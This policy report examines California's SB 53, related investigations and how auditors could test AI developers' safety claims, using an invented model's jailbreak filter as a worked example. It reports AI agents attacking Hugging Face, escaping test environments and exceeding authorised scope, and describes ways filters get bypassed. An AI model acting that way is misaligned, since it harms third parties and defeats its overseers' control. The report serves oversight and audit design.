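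Using published reports this way may discourage frankness, as X argued when the European Commission cited its risk assessment against it. When OpenAI announced its role in July, it and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. Others may have had failures and not disclosed them. But Bonta presents OpenAI's lack of openness as part of the problem, so disclosing less would not necessarily have protected it. A broader reporting duty would reduce the disadvantage of being frank, because competitors would have to report too.

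OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He added that the company would continue to share information with the Attorney General. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed unauthorised access by their models, which supports his point about the industry but does not answer the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

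### Other investigations and the first SB 53 complaint

Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI after the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Members of Congress also asked for key records, with little success.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed the investigation. According to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026), it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may influence what the FTC asks.

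The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by departing from its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" but called the framework's wording ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could bring millions of dollars in fines and that the case might set a precedent.

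Supporters of SB 53 hoped it would work this way, with an outsider comparing a published promise with a release. But a developer can more easily argue that it complied if the promise is unclear. If the framework for M, the invented model from earlier sections, required M to stay below 10% "under realistic conditions", its developer could release M after a 12% result and argue that the test had been unrealistically easy.

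There seems to be no public record of any penalty under SB 53, for this release or anything else. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A lack of penalties after less than a year is weak evidence that the law has failed, because investigations take time. But the lack of penalties means that no court has yet ruled on how specific a framework must be, or when a risk summary is misleading.

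The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, and its officials could question a weak Model Report without the public finding out.

### California's proposals for stricter rules

The disclosures had a clearer effect on proposed legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, and to growing public alarm, by ordering state agencies on 18 September to recommend stronger rules, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His announcement of the recommendations two months later cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments, Random Lengths News reports.

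According to Engadget, the monitoring duty OpenAI proposed in August would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years before making the proposal.

Several of the November recommendations would undo compromises in SB 53. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the deadline for critical ones would shrink from 15 days to 48 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom late amendments had removed from SB 53, and to former employees. CalMatters reports that developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and show that they can shut a model down in an emergency.

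The broader definition probably matters more than the shorter deadline, because no deadline helps if the developer can decide that an incident falls outside the definition. In the Hugging Face case, even a 48-hour deadline would have added little, since OpenAI made its announcement within days of the victim's.

Newsom's September order also raised the possibility of having an independent organisation verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports. The two auditing laws he signed that month regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

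*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends SB 53 as a source of evidence for future policy and adds that California must make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. In 2026, most of the evidence that prompted California to act came from sources other than SB 53, namely a victim's announcement, developers' voluntary reports and outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. This evidence concerned accidents, which governments can act on without assessing a safety argument. Officials had less reason to act on a developer's unexplained choice of threshold, because it had not visibly hurt anyone.

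### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company had the test results, staff who understood them and the power to act, so it did not need an outside reader. An outside reviewer might have needed months to get access and, after finding the same problem, would have had no power to stop the release.

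This is good evidence that a developer can act on its own safety tests even when that delays a product, but weaker evidence that disclosure rules work. OpenAI's published framework may have influenced the decision, but so may the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, the investigations that followed and the prospect of another incident. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

Because OpenAI did not release the model, SB 53 does not require a transparency report on it, and any summary of risk from internal use would be confidential. The public may never learn how often the model exceeded its scope, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether an earlier model did nearly as badly and was released anyway. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied a consistent limit or made an unusually cautious decision under pressure.

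### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The rewritten policy relies on published plans and periodic risk reports, including the August report that thezvi and METR examined.

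Anthropic therefore weakened a commitment and increased its disclosure at the same time. Outsiders now get a long argument about the risk of its models, but the company would no longer necessarily have to stop if its safeguards were found inadequate.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses and its competitors don't, the most advanced models may come from less careful companies. But that was also true when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to pause matters most when it is hardest to keep, which is also when a developer is most likely to be behind or level with its competitors.

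The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates the safety practices of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines, according to KQED. The institute could find this out because the companies had published their promises. Publication did not prevent the changes, and there is no sign that a regulator penalised any of the four companies for them.

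SB 53 makes the commitments in a published framework binding, but the developer can still amend them. Suppose a framework sets a limit of 10% on a test and a new model scores 12%. The developer could raise the limit to 15%, release the model, and take up to 30 days to publish the new limit and its reasons. The model's transparency report might mention the change at release, but a short summary would not have to. The Attorney General could challenge a dishonest justification, but SB 53 does not let him reject an honest one because he finds it unconvincing.

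Legislators could require developers to give notice before a weaker commitment takes effect, or to apply the old limit to any model they have already begun to test. Either rule would still let a developer correct a badly chosen limit, and would give customers, officials and the developer's own board time to object before M went on sale.

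## What an audit of a safety judgement would have to check

Before a customer, an official or a board could object to a developer's limit, somebody would have to work out whether the evidence supports it. Financial auditors do similar work every year on estimates, such as the cost of a lawsuit that a court has not yet decided. Their methods would work fairly well on a developer's tests and arguments, but less well on its choice of how much risk to accept. Under most AI audit schemes so far, auditors check whether the developer did what it had promised, which is easier.

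### How financial auditors test an estimate

International Standard on Auditing 540 (ISA 540), which applies in many countries, and AS 2501, which applies to listed companies in the United States, require much the same work. The IAASB, the board that writes the international standard, shows three ways to test an estimate in its flowchart *ISA 540 (Revised)*, and an auditor must use at least one.

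Suppose a company has set aside £20 million for a lawsuit. If the court rules before the auditor signs the audit report, the auditor can compare the award with the estimate. Otherwise the auditor can examine how the managers reached £20 million, or work out a separate figure or range and compare £20 million with it.

The auditor checks whether the managers' method suits its purpose, their calculations are correct, their data are relevant and reliable, and each significant assumption has a reasonable basis. Under PCAOB's *AS 2501*, an assumption is normally significant if a small change in it would greatly change the estimate, or if managers could easily bias it in their favour. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 540* (2023), the Irish version of the international standard, also requires auditors to check each assumption against those the company uses elsewhere. For example,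 managers should not base an estimate on settling a lawsuit cheaply while telling their bank that they will never settle.

An auditor who prepares a range may include only amounts that are reasonable and supported by sufficient evidence, so the auditor can't widen the range just to include the managers' figure. If the managers have not done enough to understand the uncertainty, the auditor asks them to do more. If their response is still inadequate, the auditor prepares an independent figure or range where practicable.

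Auditors also look for bias across the whole set of estimates. A company might choose low but defensible figures for the lawsuit, unpaid bills and faulty products. Each could be acceptable on its own, but together they suggest that the managers want to make profit look higher. Auditors must also compare last year's estimates with what happened, although they should not blame managers for a judgement that was appropriate given the information available at the time.

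Auditors can be biased too. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that they may anchor on the managers' figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. The international standard therefore forbids auditors to design tests that favour confirming evidence or leave out contradictory evidence. Leveson fears that safety engineers have a similar bias.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the notes to the accounts explain how the managers made the estimate and how uncertain it is. An auditor who calls the estimate "reasonable" is saying that the managers applied the accounting rules appropriately, not that the court will award £20 million.

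Auditors find accounting estimates hard to audit, even with detailed instructions. The PCAOB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements* acknowledges that this work "has proven challenging", and Compliance Week reports that the PCAOB wrote AS 2501 because inspectors frequently criticised how auditors did it.

### No failures in 300 attempts

M, the invented model from earlier sections, completed the hardest stage of a hospital attack in 3% of test runs. If 10,000 people a year tried to use M for such an attack, about 300 of them might get through that stage. Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with network attacks. The developer's testers try 300 times to get past it and fail every time. The developer concludes that the filter is effective and the remaining risk is acceptable.

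A filter that produced this result could still fail occasionally. If it let through a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is about 5% for a failure rate of 1% and lower for higher rates, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound, and 3/300 is 1%.

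At that rate, 10,000 real attempts would result in about 100 failures. The true figure could be far lower. A filter with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time and let through only about 10 of the 10,000 real attempts. Distinguishing between the two filters would require more tests.

| Test attempts, none successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 real attempts, at most about |
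|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An auditor could check this arithmetic in a few minutes. But it accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the test attempts were representative of real ones. The auditor would spend most of the audit testing that assumption and the developer's other judgements.

### Whether the tests resemble real attempts

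The auditor should read the 300 attempts before trusting the number. If the testers had ten ideas and worded each one 30 ways, and the filter responds the same way to every wording of an idea, they in effect ran ten tests. With no failures in ten tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%. The auditor should also check whether the testers tried other languages, long conversations, and requests that split an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

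An auditor would also have to check that customers get the same filter that was tested. After the test, a developer may loosen the filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model, and any of these changes could make the result obsolete. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "configuration drift". Even a good filter gives no protection where it isn't running, as Anthropic discovered with its biological-weapons filters.

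The auditor would also need the records of every round of testing before the clean result. If the filter failed 40 of the same 300 attempts in March, and engineers then adjusted it until it blocked every one, the April result would show that they had fixed 40 known holes, but little about unknown ones. To check for those, the auditor would want some new attempts that the engineers had never seen. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. They also want developers to promise not to look at auditors' private tests or train models on them without permission.

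### Whether the testers tried hard enough

A failure to get past the filter is much more reassuring when the testers were experienced hackers who spent a month trying than when they were bored and spent an afternoon. The auditor should find out who the testers were, how long they had, what they knew about the filter and whether anyone rewarded them for beating it.

Real attackers can also try again. At a failure rate of 1%, somebody who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so if the 10,000 attempts came from 100 people who made 100 each, about 63 of them would get help from M. Attackers also share what works. One person could post a successful wording online, and thousands of others could copy it the same day. The failure rate would then jump by an amount that nobody could have estimated from the original 300 attempts.

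The auditor could hire its own testers and give them as much time as the developer's testers had. Like a financial auditor's independent estimate, this would avoid anchoring on the developer's result. The auditor could also ask the developer's testers to attack a version of the filter with ten weaknesses planted in it. If they found only four, their failure to find any in the real filter would be weak evidence that it has none.

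### What rate is acceptable

If the filter let through 100 attempts and M succeeded at the hardest stage in 3% of them, about three attackers a year would get past that stage. If the filter's failure rate were 0.1%, the expected number would be 0.3. Whether either figure is acceptable depends on how much harm an attack would do, how many attacks would happen without M, and what benefits M brings. The test of 300 attempts doesn't measure any of these.

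An auditor can still test parts of the judgement. The developer's stated objective was that M would not enable an untrained person to shut down a hospital network. If the evidence allows for three people a year getting past the hardest stage, it doesn't establish that objective. The auditor could point this out without judging how many attacks society should tolerate.

Another useful check is whether the safety case is consistent with the rest of the developer's business. The developer assumed 10,000 attempts a year in its safety case. If it has told investors that it expects five times as many users next year, the auditor should ask why it doesn't expect more attackers. The auditor can also ask when the developer chose its acceptable rate, because a rate chosen before the tests is more credible than one chosen afterwards, just above the result.

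Suppose the auditor independently estimates a failure rate of 0.5% to 3% and 8,000 to 20,000 attempts a year, which gives 40 to 600 failures a year. A developer that predicted 10 failures would have to justify its figure or change it. A prediction of 100 would fall inside the range, but the developer should still tell readers that there could be 600.

The auditor would then look for a pattern in the choices. Perhaps the developer left out some ambiguous answers, tested only in English, used last year's number of attackers and assumed that each would give up quickly. If each choice cut the estimate by a third, all four together would cut it by about 80%. Each choice might be defensible on its own, but if they all lower the estimate, the developer may have been aiming for a low one.

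"Our filter blocked all 300 attempts" would be a poor disclosure, even if true. A better disclosure would add that the result is compatible with a 1% failure rate, which could mean 100 failures a year, and explain why the developer accepts that number.

After release, the auditor could compare the forecast with M's logs, as financial auditors compare forecasts with court rulings. The logs would show how many attempts the filter blocked. They would be less reliable on how many it missed, because a request that got past the filter may also look harmless to anyone who reads the log.

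### Three questions for an audit

An audit of M could ask any of three questions:

- Did the developer follow its framework? If the framework forbids release when the filter fails in more than 2% of tests, the auditor checks that the tests took place and that the result was below 2%.
- Is the safety argument sound? The auditor checks whether 300 attempts of this kind support the claim that the filter will work in real use.
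- Is the framework good enough? The auditor asks whether 2% is a sensible limit, and whether the framework covers the risks that matter.

A developer can do well on one question and badly on another, so a reader told only that M "passed an independent audit" would need to know which question the auditor asked. The table shows what existing and proposed schemes cover.

| Scheme | Did the developer follow its framework? | Is the argument sound? | Is the framework good enough? |
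|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit, from 2028 | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, if a developer hires an auditor | Possible, but not required | Possible, but not required |
| Audit clause dropped from SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| White House accord | Partly | No | No |
| AI Assurance Levels | Yes | Yes, especially from the second level | Yes, where standards exist |

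### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk.

The engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

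For M, this auditor would check whether the developer followed the 2% rule, and would probably find out if it had ignored a test that gave 3%. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether 2% is a good limit. The auditor might still be able to challenge the argument itself, because the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably decide that "our filter is effective" is misleading if it rests on ten ideas in 30 wordings each. A more timid auditor could cite the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith and not pursue the claim.

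It is unclear whether the state will see full audit reports. National Law Review says developers will share them with the emergency agency and the Attorney General, but the engrossed bill gives both redacted copies. The difference matters if the redactions cover the test results.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits under a single national standard, according to National Law Review. Illinois would let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own act only if the federal standard includes audits at least roughly as strict as those in the state act.

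### California's auditor laws and the clause it dropped

AB 1405, one of California's two auditing laws, requires anyone carrying out a "covered" AI audit from 2029 to register with the state first, according to Mondaq. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards, describe the limits of the audit and keep its records for at least ten years.

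SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. They must show that they can assess AI risks and identify suitable measures and methods for doing so. Such an organisation could examine the argument for M, and even the 2% limit, but how much it must examine will depend on criteria that a state agency must publish by May 2027.

In July 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed amending SB 53 to require yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law does not include it.

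Another part of that earlier version might have been more useful for judging M. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to publish its reasons for going ahead and the limitations of its assessments. It would also have had to say how far outsiders could reproduce those assessments. An audit of compliance alone would not have supplied this information, and the final law does not require developers to disclose it.

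### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

The auditor's task is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is narrower than a full check of a framework. If M's developer intended the filter to block 98% of attempts, the auditor would test whether it did, but would not have to assess whether 98% was enough.

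Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. They know the subject well, but they would be setting the standards they later have to meet. The board committee is a good feature because its members can act on an auditor's findings without waiting for a regulator.

### The AI Assurance Levels

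Brundage and colleagues want auditors at all four of their AI Assurance Levels to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The table applies these levels to M's filter.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could do for M | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through an online connection, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Make its own attempts to beat the filter | Skilled attackers do better; practice differs from the documents |
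| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, the full safety case, staff from several departments | Repeat the developer's tests, spot selective reporting, confirm that customers get the tested filter | Problems lie outside the samples; the developer conceals something for a long time |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, record or decision | Follow every change to the filter as it happens | Very sophisticated deception |
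| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, computing hardware, sites inspected at short notice | Detect a hidden copy of M that runs without the filter | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

The costs are rough guesses by people who favour auditing. In January 2026 they thought the first level could be achieved immediately and expected the second by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

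An audit at the first level would catch some serious mistakes, such as a filter that fails against standard attacks. But the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and so would probably miss a false count of earlier test rounds. At the second level, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks most or all of the safety case. Of the two levels that seemed feasible in 2026, only the second could properly test the claim about 300 attempts.

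A higher level makes the auditor more confident, but it doesn't change the question the auditor is answering. At the fourth level, an auditor could be almost certain that M's developer had kept to its 2% limit, even if the developer had tried to cheat, and still have no view on whether 2% was too high.

### Access and competence

An auditor needs the 300 transcripts, the records of earlier rounds and the chance to attack the filter. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but lets the developer restrict their notes and copies and require them to read the materials on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but they would also make it harder to ask an outside specialist about a suspicious transcript.

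Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments in which the auditor cannot leak the model and the developer cannot watch the auditor's tests, because a developer who saw the tests could tune the filter to those particular attacks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, though only with small models that were not in commercial use.

When a developer refuses access without a good reason, the group wants the auditor to assume the worst. Under a comparable rule, financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence about an estimate must consider how that affects their opinion on the accounts. An auditor who could not see M's earlier test rounds should not leave them out of the report.

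Few people could do the whole audit alone. An accountant knows how to sample records and look for bias but may not recognise a weak attack on a filter, while a hacker may recognise one but lack the accountant's skills. Illinois accepts auditors who employ or hire experts in frontier AI safety. The group's solution is a lead auditor who brings in specialists and takes responsibility for the whole result. Accounting firms already work this way when they need an engineer or a property valuer.

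### Independence and pay

Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. California's AB 1405 forbids auditors to review their own earlier work or to audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

Nothing in the Illinois bill, however, would stop M's developer from dropping a critical auditor, as X did.

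An auditor with few clients has more reason to fear losing one, and there are few frontier developers. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be that many. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take other kinds of work as well. At their third level, somebody other than the developer would have to pay, and they wanted progress on such arrangements by the end of 2026.

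Many experts also own shares in the companies they know best. The group would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the developer but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. That is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, as long as a shareholder is not the only one who understands the filter.

### Liability

Under SB 813, if somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq finds the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This gives developers a reason to pay for audits that the law does not require.

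It could also reward the wrong kind of audit. Suppose attackers use M to shut down a hospital and the patients sue. If an auditor confirmed only that the developer followed its 2% rule, the audit should carry little weight against a claim that the rule itself was careless. A court would have to read the audit's scope to see this, and the developer's lawyers would have no reason to point it out.

Auditors also face legal risks. A tester who attacks a filter may break the developer's terms of use, and Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, provided that auditors follow established practice. That condition matters because an auditor who could never be sued would have little to lose by approving M without reading the transcripts. But fear of a lawsuit over every sentence might lead auditors to use the vague language common in reports on company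 accounts.

### Audits and release cycles

A yearly audit suits company accounts, which cover a year, but M might be on sale for only six months. Even METR's lighter reviews took four to ten weeks, and a second-level audit would take months.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as its rate of change requires. An auditor could examine things that change slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and software would monitor filters and settings for changes between reviews. The auditor would list the conditions on which the conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse if any of them stopped being true.

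In January, M's auditor could approve the test method, the testers' qualifications and the reasons for the 2% limit. When M's successor arrived in June, the auditor would need only to run new attempts, check that the assumptions still held and confirm which filter customers would get, which might take a couple of weeks. But a successor with new abilities could make the January work irrelevant, and the developer should not be the only one to decide whether that has happened.

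In a September 2026 order, Governor Newsom asked experts to consider placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. An auditor on the premises could follow the tests as they happened and raise doubts before the developer announced a release date. But auditors who share an office with engineers for a year may find it harder to fail the engineers' work.

### The objection that there are no agreed criteria

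Brundage and colleagues admit that no set of criteria for auditing AI safety is universally accepted or sufficiently detailed. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these do not specify how many bypass attempts a filter must withstand. The auditor might then borrow the developer's criteria, as the platform auditors mostly did, or present a personal opinion as an audit.

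Accounting standards do not give the right answer for a lawsuit either. They set out what managers should estimate and how auditors should test the work, and leave the rest to professional judgement. But accountants at least agree that the £20 million should reflect what the company will probably have to pay, while developers have not agreed on what a filter's failure rate should be measured against.

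Many faults in a safety argument are faults under any criteria. An auditor does not need an agreed limit to report that 300 attempts without a failure are too few to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%, that the testers tried only ten ideas, or that the developer left out an earlier round of testing. METR and the Arcadia team found problems of this kind in real safety arguments without an official set of criteria.

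Criteria can also develop through use. Platform auditors could judge child protection on a firmer basis once the European Commission published guidelines on it. If several AI auditors published the limits they encountered and the reasons developers gave for them, a developer with an unusually lenient limit would stand out. But waiting for developers to converge could make a common bad practice the standard.

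The objection is therefore strongest against audits of whether a framework is good enough. An auditor that declared 2% acceptable would be making a decision about public risk without the authority to do so. A legislature or regulator could set the limit, and the auditor could tell it what meeting each possible limit would involve. At a limit of 1%, M's filter would just pass with its 300 clean attempts, if the attempts were good ones. At 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 clean attempts.
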